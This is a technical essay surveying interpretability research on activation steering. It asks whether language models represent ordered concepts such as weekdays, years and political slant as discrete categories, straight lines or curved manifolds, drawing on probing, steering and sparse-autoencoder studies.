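# Discrete steering vectors and continuous manifold steering: are concepts in language models categorical or graded?

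## Activations, steering vectors and three ways to store an ordered concept

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, without rewording the prompt or retraining the model. In the most common form, a researcher adds one fixed vector, called a steering vector, to the activations. Researchers have used steering vectors to make models more truthful, more positive in tone or less likely to refuse requests.

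Those concepts have two poles, but others, such as weekdays, ages, historical eras and lengths of time, have several ordered values. It is an open question whether steering can bring a model to an intermediate state, such as Wednesday between Monday and Friday, or the language of a transitional period between two eras. The answer depends on how the model stores the concept, and researchers disagree on whether it stores the values as separate clusters, points on a straight line or points on a smooth curve.

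### Activations and centroids

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next token from the ones before it. Inside the model every token has a vector, typically a few thousand numbers long, which passes through a stack of layers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Manifold Steering*, write the update at layer l as

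h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where a(l) is the contribution of attention, which gathers information from earlier tokens, and m(l) is the contribution of a small network that transforms the result. Each layer only adds to what it receives, so the vector behaves like a running total. Researchers call this total the residual stream. An activation is its value at one layer and one token position. The activation at a prompt's last token can draw on the whole prompt, and many experiments take their measurements there.

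An activation of 4,000 numbers is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the point as having a position along thousands of directions at once, and its position along one direction can reflect how strongly one property is present.

A single activation mixes the concept of interest with topic, wording, length and much else, so researchers usually average many activations. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked a model questions such as which day comes two days after Monday and which comes three days after Sunday, then averaged the activations of all questions with the same answer. The average for Wednesday is called the Wednesday centroid. Averaging tends to cancel out whatever the questions do not share. However,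 a centroid does not show how widely the activations scatter around it, and seven weekdays yield only seven centroids, however many prompts are used.

People can't visualize 4,000 dimensions, so researchers reduce them, most often by principal component analysis. This method finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. Keeping the first few directions, or components, gives a projection. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps count of the characters in a line of text. They computed a centroid for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six components held 95% of the variance among the centroids. A plot of only two or three components can mislead. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy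 and Whiteley (2025) added a third component to a well-known two-dimensional view of weekdays and months, and found that the shapes weave through the extra dimension.

### How a steering vector works

The standard recipe starts from two sets of prompts or texts, one with a property and one without it. The steering vector is the difference between their centroids:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of steering methods, used 144 texts per concept. In half of them, a language model had included the concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answer to an instruction. The other half were ordinary answers. *DISCO* (2025) describes the difference between the mean activations of two such sets as the most common form of steering vector. Its weak point is the choice of texts. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) points out that the two sets often also differ in length, syntax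 or answer format, and the vector then includes those differences.

To apply the vector, the researcher adds it to the activation h while the model is running:

h' = h + λv

The number λ sets how far the activation moves. Steering takes an activation at μ₋ to μ₋ + λ(μ₊ − μ₋), which equals (1 − λ)μ₋ + λμ₊. The activation stays at μ₋ when λ = 0, lands halfway between the centroids when λ = 0.5, and reaches μ₊ when λ = 1. A λ above 1 moves it past μ₊, and a negative λ moves it in the opposite direction. For an activation that starts at μ₋, adding a scaled steering vector is therefore the same operation as interpolating between the two centroids, and both count as linear steering. An activation that starts elsewhere moves parallel to the line through the centroids.

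Values of λ from different papers are not comparable. Wu and colleagues scale v to length 1 and then search for a good strength. *Time Travel Engine* (An, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which steers models towards the language of past eras, sets the length of the added vector relative to the activation it changes. Its λ is between 0.05 and 0.15, so the added vector is 5 to 15% as long as the activation.

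### The linear representation hypothesis

The case for steering this way rests on the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a network represents each concept as a direction in its activation space, and that an activation is a sum of these directions, each weighted by how strongly its concept is present. If so, moving an activation along one direction should change one concept and leave the others mostly unchanged.

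The phrase is widely but loosely used. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 612 papers that had used it by December 2025, 447 of them from that year alone. They separate a strong version, in which all concepts a network uses are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. A single curved concept would refute the strong version, but almost nothing could refute the weak one, and support for it from one concept does not carry over to the next. It may not even carry over to a different description of the same concept. In one case the survey recounts, researchers used a linear classifier to read the colour of pieces on an Othello board from a model's activations. The classifier was 62 to 75% accurate when the pieces were labelled black or white, and 99% accurate when they were labelled "mine" or "yours". Lee and colleagues conclude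 that a claim of linearity only has a definite meaning for a stated model, layer, concept and dataset. This seems right, and it means that weekdays, eras and ages each need their own test.

"Linear" also has two senses. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), acknowledges that an earlier definition conflated them. The first is that each concept has a single dimension. The second, which Olah considers more important, is that concepts combine by addition and that a concept's vector gets longer, without changing direction, when the concept is more strongly present. A concept whose values lie around a loop can still be linear in the second sense, so finding that weekdays form a circle counts against a single weekday direction but does not refute the idea that activations are sums.

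### Clusters, a line or a curve

Modell and colleagues give a general rule for predicting the shape of a concept's representation. If the concept's values map one to one and continuously to their representations, the representation has the same topology as the set of values. A concept with m separate values gives m separate points, an interval gives a curve with two ends, and a circle gives a loop. The rule does not determine which set of values a model has learned. For example, a model could have learned weekdays as seven separate names or as a continuous cycle through every hour of the week.

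In a categorical code, the model has learned separate values and nothing else. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) mentions dog breeds as a likely example, with each breed on its own axis. If the centroid of each category is at distance 1 from the origin along its own perpendicular axis, all pairs of centroids are about 1.41 apart, so Monday is no closer to Tuesday than to Friday. The point halfway between Monday and Friday is 0.71 from each of them and 1.22 from Wednesday. Steering to that point should give Monday, Friday, an unstable mixture of the two or nonsense, and there is no reason to expect Wednesday.

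If the centroids lie in order along a straight line, one principal component captures nearly all the variation between them, and changing λ moves an activation through the concept's values in order. The centroids need not be evenly spaced. Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, report that time horizons from one day to five hundred years line up roughly by their logarithm. With exactly logarithmic spacing, the midpoint of that range would be about fourteen months rather than 250 years. Both this hypothesis and the next describe a graded code, since position varies continuously with the concept's value.

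On a smooth curve, neighbouring values are still close together, but the direction from one to the next keeps changing. A straight path between two distant centroids leaves the curve and crosses a region that ordinary prompts may never reach. How much this matters for steering depends on how strongly the curve bends. If the values lie on a half circle of radius 1, with the lowest at one end and the highest at the other, the midpoint of the straight path is the centre of the circle. It is at distance 1 from every value on the arc, so it is no nearer to the middle value than to the extremes. On a shallow arc, the midpoint is still closest to the middle value, and linear steering may work well enough.

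Linear regression can predict a value accurately even when the activations that represent it lie on a curve, so a good linear fit does not show that the representation is a straight line. Gurnee and colleagues used linear regression to predict the character count from activations with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect, yet the centroids lay on a twisting curve in six dimensions. A direction that predicts a value well may therefore not be a good direction for steering.

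### Order and the space between

Two questions are easy to confuse. The first is whether the centroids of neighbouring values lie next to each other. The second is whether anything lies between the centroids and, if so, whether the model uses it.

*Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, Goodfire's plain-language account of its weekday experiments, describes the activations as seven clusters in a circle, so "clusters" and "curve" are both accurate. A spline, a smooth curve fitted through a sequence of points, will join these clusters into a loop even if the model never produces an activation between two of them. The loop therefore shows that the days have an order, but not whether the model represents anything between them. Olah suggested testing whether the model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, which would be some evidence of a continuous representation.

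Gurnee and colleagues found ten separate features for the character count, each active over its own range of counts, with two active at a time for most counts. Blending two or three neighbouring features closely reproduced all 150 centroids. Even with points filling the gaps, one can describe the result as ten discrete units or as one continuous curve. The weekday case differs because its centroids include no points between one day and the next.

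Researchers can test whether the model uses the space between two values of a concept by putting an activation there and looking at the output. However, an average score over many outputs cannot distinguish an intermediate state from a mixture of extremes. For example, if a model steered halfway between age 20 and age 60 answers "20" half the time and "60" the other half, its average answer is 40, even though it never answers "40".

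### What "discrete" and "manifold" steering refer to

Researchers use "discrete steering" or similar terms for three different practices. Some use one vector for a whole axis. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026) uses a single direction, from a sentence's strictly logical reading to the reading a listener would normally infer, and aims to produce graded effects by varying only the strength. Others build one vector per category. An and colleagues make a separate vector for each era, and Sofroniew and colleagues, according to *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026), used 171 emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Still others switch a model from one category to another by adding the target category's vector. In *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026), vectors averaged over a category's items made Gemma-9B's next concept fall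 into the target category with a probability of up to 0.68.

Successful switching fits all three hypotheses, because clusters, lines and curves all have distinct centroids to aim at. If a single axis vector fails at medium strength, that is evidence against a straight line, but it does not distinguish a curve from a set of clusters.

"Manifold steering" has two meanings. Huang and colleagues use it for a method that reduces overthinking, in which reasoning models repeatedly check an answer. They took the difference between the centroids of long-winded and concise reasoning and removed that direction from the model's activations. At high strengths, the answers grew longer again and the model could end up printing endless zeros. To fix this, they projected the vector onto the leading principal components of the activations, which removes the parts outside a low-dimensional subspace. The "manifold"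 here is that flat subspace, and the projected vector is still one straight direction. Wurgaft and colleagues instead move the activation along a spline fitted through the centroids, so the direction of movement changes from point to point. Because Huang's method doesn't follow a curve, its good results are not evidence that a concept is curved.

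## The case for a single direction

A graded concept doesn't require a curve, because an activation can have any position along a single direction. For an activation h and a direction d of length 1, that position is the projection h · d, and adding λd to h raises it by exactly λ. Researchers build most steering vectors from two extremes, but positions along the resulting direction aren't limited to those two values.

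The values need not be evenly spaced. Suppose the activation for a value x is

h(x) = h₀ + f(x)d

where f is any function that rises with x. Every activation then lies on one straight line, and f determines only the spacing. If f is a logarithm, as Gupta and Shenk roughly found for time horizons, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are equally far apart.

Plain numbers may work similarly. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) used linear probes, which are regressions or classifiers that read a property from activations. In Mistral-7B, a probe predicted the logarithm of numbers in decimal or scientific notation with an R² above 0.998, but the R² was only 0.51 for numbers from scientific papers. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether the scale is logarithmic or linear. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) argues that both findings can be right, because a smooth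 logarithmic scale is nearly linear over a short range and linear probes can succeed on it.

### Dates and places

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, provided much of the early evidence that a direction can represent a graded quantity. They ran tens of thousands of names through the Llama-2 models and recorded the activation at each name's last token. They trained linear probes on these activations to predict where a place is, when a historical figure died, or when a song, film, book or headline came out. For comparison, they also trained small neural networks, which can decode curved representations too. The networks should have done clearly better if the linear probes had missed much of the information.

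These results are for the largest model, Llama-2-70B. The last two columns give the share of names whose predictions were closer to the true answer than the right name's prediction. Lower is better, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Dataset | R², linear probe | R², neural network | Error, ordinary test | Error, whole block left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
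| US places | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | 0.359 | 0.312 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 0.835 | 0.839 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | 0.746 | 0.739 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

For the last column, Gurnee and Tegmark left a whole country, state, borough, century, decade or year out of the probe's training and then tested the probe on it. They did this because a probe could score well even if the model had only a separate feature for each country. The probe could assign each feature the latitude of its country, and the geography would then be in the probe, not in the model. For historical figures, leaving out a century made almost no difference. Unrelated century features could not produce this result, because the probe would have no information about where the missing century belongs. For countries, the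 error more than doubled but stayed far below chance.

This is good evidence against the simplest categorical code, at least for dates. It does not rule out overlapping features that cross century and country boundaries. Gurnee and Tegmark suspected that the model locates each name relative to a mesh of discrete reference points, at several levels of detail.

The scores may also come partly from spelling, since place names often reveal their region. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that spelling accounts for half to two-thirds of the raw R² for world and US places. The probes still recovered 63 to 77% of the variance that spelling left unexplained. For New York City, the scores could reflect knowledge of the city, clues in the names, or both.

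### Shifting a birth year step by step

A probe can read information that the model never uses. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, therefore changed the activations and observed the model's answers. For each of six properties, they used partial least squares regression on 1,000 people or places to find directions along which activations vary with the model's answers. They then moved activations along one direction at a time, over the range found in ordinary activations.

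In one example, they asked Llama 2 13B for the birth year of the philosopher Karl Popper, who was born in 1902, while moving the activations along one of the six most predictive directions. On a scale from −1 to 1, the model output 1880 at −1, 1902 at 0, 1929 at 0.2, 1957 at 0.4, 1964 at 0.5, 1968 at 0.6 and 2012 at 0.8. These are single answers, so the intermediate years are the model's actual outputs and not a result of averaging.

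The control is coarse, however. The 21 strengths in the published example gave only eight different years. The direction that worked best was the fifth most predictive, and moving along the most predictive one produced the year 1619 at some strengths. For the population of the German town of Zittau, the first step upwards raised the answer from 40,000 to 10 million, and later steps raised it to 7.5 billion. Heinzerling and Inui suspect that these jumps are partly due to how the model splits numbers into tokens and how often some numbers appear in its training data.

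Across 100 test cases per property, the rank correlation between edit strength and the model's answer averaged 0.84 for birth years, 0.88 for elevation and 0.65 for population, where 1 means that the answers never move the wrong way. Moving along a birth-year direction also shifted stated death years, with a correlation of 0.68. That is partly expected because people born later usually die later, but the mean correlation across all untargeted properties was still 0.58. Most of the predictive information also occupied two to six dimensions instead of one, and Heinzerling and Inui acknowledge that editing along one direction is probably too simple. Their experiment is better evidence that moving along a line changes answers in order than that each property has its own line.

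### Calendar years in five languages

If years lie on a straight line, every step from one year to the next should point the same way. Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, set up this test for the years 1990 to 2024 in English, German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa. For each language they computed a centroid c(y) for every year y, averaging over date formats, and defined the step to the next year as

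s(y) = c(y+1) − c(y)

They then defined the overall direction as the average of the 34 steps. The centroids in between cancel out, so this average equals the last centroid minus the first, divided by 34, however much the path bends between them. A bend would show up in how closely the individual steps agree with the average, but Bhatia and colleagues report no figure for that. Low agreement would not by itself show a bend, because an error in one centroid pushes the steps before and after it in opposite directions, so noise can make a straight path zigzag.

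Their evidence comes instead from linear probes and principal component plots of a Qwen 3 model. In the plots, the path through the years is tangled at the input. For English, German and Chinese, it starts to straighten by layer 14 and is nearly straight by layer 21, while the Hausa years remain clustered. Across models, a better linear fit correlated with more accurate answers about dates and times in English (r = 0.77) and Chinese (r = 0.75), but hardly at all in Hausa (r = 0.10). This suggests that a linear order of years is useful to models, although Bhatia and colleagues note that the evidence is only correlational. Neither the probes nor the plots establish that the path is straight.

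### Why steady steering can cause a sudden switch

Steering often has little effect at first and then changes a model's behaviour abruptly. This looks like a jump between two categories, but steady movement along one direction can produce it too. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, explain why. Let p be the probability that the model's answer matches a concept, such as a persona. The odds are p/(1 − p). If a linear function of the activation gives the logarithm of the odds, each unit of steering adds the same amount to it:

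log(p/(1 − p)) = am + b

Here m is the steering strength, b is the log-odds without steering and a is the effect of one unit. Solving for p gives

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(am + b)))

which is an S-shaped curve. With a = 2 and b = −4, for example, p is 2% without steering, 12% at strength 1, 50% at strength 2, 88% at strength 3 and 98% at strength 4. The activation moves equally far each time, but most of the change in behaviour happens between strengths 1 and 3.

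Bigelow and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five personas, including psychopathy and narcissism. They asked the model whether it would say various statements, and measured the probability of the answer that fits the persona. They varied the steering strength and the number of example answers in the prompt, up to 128. In their mathematical model, steering and examples both add to the log-odds, so a strength that has no effect with a short prompt can change the behaviour with a longer one. For steering strengths left out of the fit, predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98.

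A sudden switch therefore does not show that the model has a categorical code, nor is the S-shaped curve evidence for a graded one. At p = 0.5 the model is equally likely to give either answer, which is a mixture of two extremes rather than an intermediate state. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only concepts with two values.

A made-up example with three values shows what would count as evidence. A language model computes a score for each possible answer and turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose that steering at strength λ gives "low" a score of 0, "middle" a score of 10λ − 3 and "high" a score of 20λ − 10. The most likely answer is "low" at λ = 0 (95%), "middle" at λ = 0.5 (79%) and "high" at λ = 1 (95%). Steering along one straight direction therefore reaches all three values. If the score for "middle" is 10λ − 8 instead, its probability never exceeds about 2%,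 and the most likely answer switches directly from "low" to "high". The probability of "high" follows an S-shaped curve in both cases, so distinguishing them requires measuring the probability of "middle".

In real models, a token's probability can rise and then fall as steering along a single direction gets stronger. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved for a simplified model that most tokens' probabilities peak at one strength, while a few only rise or only fall. They saw the same pattern in eleven language models. The probability that a concept appears in the output followed a mostly S-shaped curve. However, their tokens were words related to a concept such as "evil", not the ordered values of a scale.

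### Political slant and sentiment

Political slant is a good test because political scientists measure it in degrees. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, prompted three models to write statements by each of 552 US politicians. They trained linear probes to predict each politician's DW-NOMINATE score, which places lawmakers between −1 (most liberal) and 1 (most conservative) based on their votes. The probes' inputs were the outputs of attention heads, the units that make up the attention step. The best single heads reached rank correlations of 0.85 to 0.86, and neural networks used in place of the linear probes did about equally well. Averaging the 32 best heads raised the correlation to between 0.86 and 0.89. The same probes predicted the slant of news outlets, with a correlation of 0.80 for Llama-2-7b-chat.

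Party membership could explain much of this. If two parties are equally large and do not overlap on the scale, a probe that separates them perfectly but orders the members of each party at random has a rank correlation of 0.75. The published correlations are higher, so the probes probably detect some differences within parties. The result for news outlets also suggests that the probes detect something more general than party membership. Kim and colleagues steered the models' answers in a liberal or conservative direction, but this is a weaker result than producing a chosen degree of slant.

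In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) reversed the political slant of a model's answers by steering along a single direction. She trained a probe on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress and steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct along the probe's direction, at 15 to 30% of the activation's length. When steered left, the model described Medicare for All, a proposal for universal public health insurance, as more equitable and effective. When steered right, it invented a quotation in which a real congressman called the proposal a nightmare for taxpayers. After she removed the direction, some answers were neutral and others were still partisan.

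The usual steering vector, the difference between the Republican and Democratic centroids, separated the parties much less well than the probe did (0.715 against 0.945, where chance is 0.5). Tam takes this as a sign that the representation has several dimensions. That may be right, but a trained probe can also do better by correcting for topic or style that happens to vary along the line between the centroids.

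Work on sentiment has mostly tested the two poles, positive and negative. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* reports that one direction captures most of sentiment, with these poles at opposite ends. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) uses a single direction to turn positive Yelp reviews negative and vice versa, and describes this as coarse-grained control.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) reports smoother control, though in a model that produces speech. Increasing the strength of one emotion feature from −60 to 60 raised the average similarity to the target emotion smoothly from about 0.77 to 0.86. Because this is an average, it is weaker evidence that concepts are graded than Popper's birth years.

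### Cycles and excessive strengths

A single direction cannot represent a cycle. If the weekdays lie evenly around a circle, projecting them onto the line through Monday and the centre puts Tuesday and Sunday at the same point, so moving along that line cannot take a model through the days in order. Heinzerling and Inui acknowledge this problem for longitude, where 180° east and 180° west are the same meridian. They included longitude because it increases steadily almost everywhere else, but the rank correlation between steering strength and the model's answer was only 0.55.

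Text also degrades when steering is too strong. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved for their simplified model that the error in predicting ordinary text grows with the square of the steering strength when the strength is small. At very large strengths, the output no longer depends on the prompt. Bigelow and colleagues restrict their account to moderate strengths, and they found no clear effect of steering in some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct.

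The maximum useful steering strength depends on the vector. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steers a model that reads images and text, using the difference between the centroids for threatening and neutral scenes as the vector. This vector has a length of 33 to 59, while the activations have an average length of 244 to 391. Scaling the vector to the length of the activation would therefore move the activation about seven times the distance between the two centroids, which the paper predicts would produce broken text instead of a graded change.

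Such failures are weak evidence about whether the concept lies on a straight line, because ordinary activations would cover only part of that line and any method can steer past the ends. Broken text at a point between two centroids would be stronger evidence against a straight line, because activations there should be ordinary if the line is straight.

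## The case for separate categories

Language models read and write discrete tokens. There is a token for Wednesday and one for Thursday, but none for anything in between, and training rewards a model for predicting the right token. A model that stored seven separate weekdays could therefore do well on most text about weekdays.

Separate categories may also protect a model from errors. If a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, the concepts' directions overlap, so activating one concept also slightly activates others. Treating every activation near "Wednesday" as Wednesday would remove this interference. *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) suggests that such error correction may explain why small changes to GPT-2's activations barely affect its output.

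When a network is trained to sort inputs into classes, its final-layer activations for each class converge to a single point late in training. These points are the corners of a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle to any number of corners. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) describes how researchers found a similar geometry in language models by treating next-token prediction as classification with soft labels, where each label is a set of probabilities rather than one correct class. Soft labels matter for ordered concepts such as days of the week. If Tuesday and Wednesday are plausible in many of the same sentences, training puts less pressure on the model to keep them as far apart as Tuesday and Saturday.

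### Categories as the corners of a simplex

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, worked out what this geometry should look like for categories such as mammal, bird and fish. They considered only the last layer, where the model gives each token y the score h · g(y). Here h is the final activation and g(y) is the token's output vector, both in coordinates chosen to make unrelated concepts perpendicular. Adding a vector v to h changes the log-odds of "dog" against "cat" by

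v · (g(dog) − g(cat))

A vector for "animal" should make the model more likely to write about animals without favouring dogs over cats. The change must therefore be zero for every pair of animals. With a suitable choice of origin, this means that

v · g(y) = b if y is an animal, and 0 if it is not

where b is a positive constant. "Cat" is then exactly as much an animal as "dog" is, so membership has no degrees.

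Each category has its own vector. Park and colleagues proved that if a model can produce every possible mixture of probabilities over a set of categories, the vectors for those categories are the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four. Every corner of a simplex connects directly to every other, so no category comes first or lies between two others. Steering from mammal to fish should therefore not pass through bird.

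An ordered set is harder to fit into this scheme. The proof relies on the fact that if three categories lie on a line, moving along it cannot make the third more likely without changing the odds between the first two. For animals, a model needs to be able to raise one category's probability without changing the odds between the others, because a text can favour fish without favouring birds over mammals. For cold, warm and hot, evidence for "hot" usually favours "warm" over "cold" as well, so the model loses less by using a line. The weekdays show a similar dependence between neighbours. Goodfire found that when Llama 3.1 8B answers Monday, it gives Sunday and Tuesday more probability than Thursday.

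Even so, the output vectors cannot lie exactly on a line. If g(warm) were halfway between g(cold) and g(hot), the score for "warm" would always be the average of the other two scores, and "warm" could never be the single most likely answer. For "warm" to be the most likely answer, its vector must lie off the line, so the three vectors form a triangle. But any three points on a bending curve also form a triangle, and a simplex need not have sides of equal length. Seven weekdays can be the corners of a simplex and still lie in order around a loop, so finding a simplex does not show that a concept has no order.

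Park and colleagues tested their account on Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B, using 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and tested it on the rest. The theory predicts a score of 1 for words in the category and 0 for other words. In Gemma-2B, the held-out words averaged close to 1 for most noun categories, and random words averaged close to 0. When they shuffled the output vectors among the words, the held-out words also averaged about 0.

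They also calculated the effect of adding the vector from plant to animal. On average, it raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.13 and changed the log-odds of reptiles against mammals by only −0.06. However, the reptile-mammal change had a standard deviation of 1.22 across word pairs, so the odds for individual pairs often shifted by a factor of three or more.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the simplices are trivial. It reports that five nonsense categories, each made of about a hundred unrelated things, also formed simplices. Animal categories still formed them when random numbers replaced the model's trained output vectors. Gemma-2B's activations have 2,048 dimensions, and a handful of random points in that many dimensions will almost never share a line or a plane.

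In reply, Park pointed to new baselines for a different result, that the step from a broad category to a narrower one is perpendicular to the broad category's vector. When each category's vector came from a separate sample of its words, this result held for real categories but not for shuffled words. Park gave no such baseline for the simplices in the reply, and conceded that individual words scatter slightly around the corners.

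The critique seems right about the simplices. The test on held-out words is better evidence, but it shows only that the members of a category have something in common. Words for temperatures could share a "temperature" component and still differ in position on a scale. The results also concern only the last layer, and Park and colleagues leave open the geometry of earlier layers, where researchers usually steer.

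### How sparse autoencoders split a curve

Sparse autoencoders can make a graded concept look like a set of categories. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

For any one activation, most of the weights z are zero. Researchers call the directions features and label each one by the texts that activate it. In Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, published in May 2026, one feature covers the cold end of a temperature curve and is labeled "Cold weather and its effects", while another covers the hot end. Someone who looked only at the labels might conclude that the model has separate categories for cold and hot.

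To find out how such features arise, Goodfire trained an autoencoder on artificial data that contained rings, spheres, Möbius strips and other continuous shapes. The result depended on how many directions the autoencoder used to reconstruct each point:

- **Shattering:** each point on the shape gets its own feature.
- **Compact capture:** a few shared features act as coordinates for the whole shape.
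- **Dilution:** a moderate number of features each cover a region, and the regions overlap.

Activations from real language models produced dilution.

An autoencoder's settings can make it split a continuous shape into separate features. For example, two perpendicular directions can describe every point on a circle of radius 1 if their weights can be negative, but nearly every point needs both directions at once. An autoencoder limited to one feature at a time needs features all the way around the circle. With 36 narrow features spaced 10 degrees apart, every point is within 5 degrees of a feature, and the largest error is sin 5°, or about 0.09.

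Goodfire groups autoencoder features whose activations are statistically dependent, then examines the space that each group spans. In Llama 3.1 8B, this recovered several curved structures that no single feature revealed. But an autoencoder would produce one feature per value whether the values were separate or lay on a continuous curve, so finding such features is not evidence for either hypothesis.

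### Plateaus and stable regions

Experiments that change activations provide more direct evidence for separate states. When Heimersheim and Mendel gradually moved a GPT-2 activation towards the activation from another text, the output hardly changed at first, which they called an activation plateau. They also reported that the output was more sensitive to movement towards real activations than in random directions, but later said they were less confident in that result.

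Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied plateaus in the OLMo and Qwen2 model families. They took two prompts and recorded A and B, the activations at the last token after the first layer. They then ran the first prompt again with its activation replaced by A + α(B − A), for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, and measured how far the final-layer activation had moved:

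d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

where F stands for the remaining layers. This is linear steering between two individual activations.

One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", for which the most likely next words were "quiet" and "a" respectively. As α increased, the output barely changed at first, then changed abruptly, then barely changed again. For similar prompts, such as a pair mentioning a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the change was close to linear. Janiak and colleagues conclude that dissimilar prompts occupy different stable regions and that similar prompts probably share one. But they scaled each curve to end at 1, so the mist and dust curve does not show how much the output changed in total.

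Janiak and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. The jump was sharper in larger models and became sharper during training, while the outputs of models with random weights changed almost linearly. Models therefore learn these boundaries. When the activation was changed after layer 7 instead of layer 1, the curves were smoother but still had a clear jump. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

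This is the best evidence that models treat a range of activations as one state. It is weak evidence about ordered concepts, though, because there is no intermediate state between "very" and "in" for a model to represent. A stronger test would be to move an activation from Monday to Friday and check whether the output plateaus at each day in between.

### Categorical perception of numbers

Psychologists test for categorical perception, in which people hear or see a continuous range of stimuli as separate categories and notice a difference more easily when it crosses a category boundary. Speech sounds are the classic example. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, looked for a similar effect in six models with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters.

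Cacioli placed numbers in sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed", computed a centroid for each number, and measured the distances between all pairs of centroids. Cacioli then compared two formulas for predicting these distances. The continuous formula was the difference between the numbers' logarithms. The other formula added 1 to this difference if the two numbers were on opposite sides of a boundary, such as the one between 9 and 10. For 9 and 10, the continuous formula predicts 0.11 and the other predicts 1.11. For 4 and 9, which are on the same side, both predict 0.81.

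The table shows how much the rank correlation with the measured distances changes when the formula includes the boundary. Each range spans the six models' averages over their middle layers.

| Stimuli | Boundary tested | Change in correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers 4 to 20 | 10 (new digit) | +0.023 to +0.087 |
| Numbers 70 to 130 | 100 (new digit) | +0.162 to +0.476 |
| Numbers 130 to 170 | 150 (no new digit) | +0.012 to +0.042 |
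| Temperatures, −20 to 100 °C | about 22 °C (cold or hot) | −0.069 to −0.009 |
| Invented words in a stated order | position matching 10 | +0.004 to +0.017 |

There is a break where numbers gain a digit. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as an average step, compared with 0.9 to 1.1 times at a control position, 15. But the numbers on either side did not collapse into two clusters. In each model's best layer, the continuous formula alone had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.93 for the numbers 4 to 20. This looks like a graded code with a gap between 9 and 10.

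The gap seems to come from how people write numbers, not from knowledge of a category. It appeared in all six models, but only the Gemma and Qwen models switched their answer near 10 when asked whether a number had one digit or two. It appeared even in Llama 3, which encodes both "9" and "10" as single tokens, so the gap doesn't require a change in the number of tokens. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 had similar gaps, which is relevant to the suggestion that instruction tuning clusters historical eras.

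Cacioli also argues that knowing a category is not enough to create a gap, because none appeared between cold and hot. This evidence is weaker because people do not agree on an exact temperature where cold ends. The temperatures also included negative numbers and numbers of different lengths, which could have hidden a small effect.

In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Cacioli also moved activations along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers. At layer 5, this changed the model's confidence about which of two numbers was larger by 0.62 logits (the model's raw scores). At layer 16, the change was only 0.02, even though the gap between the two groups' centroids is clearest in the middle and later layers. A clear gap at a layer therefore doesn't guarantee that the model uses it there.

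### A sharp boundary from a continuous variable

The main objection to the categorical view is that, as with sudden switches under steering, the variable behind a sharp change in output may be continuous. Suppose a model stores people's ages along a straight line. If asked whether someone is old enough to vote, it should switch from "no" to "yes" at 18 and give the same answer for 30 and 50. If asked how old the person is, it should give different answers for 30 and 50. The voting answer stays the same above 18 because of what the question asks, even though the activation still holds the exact age.

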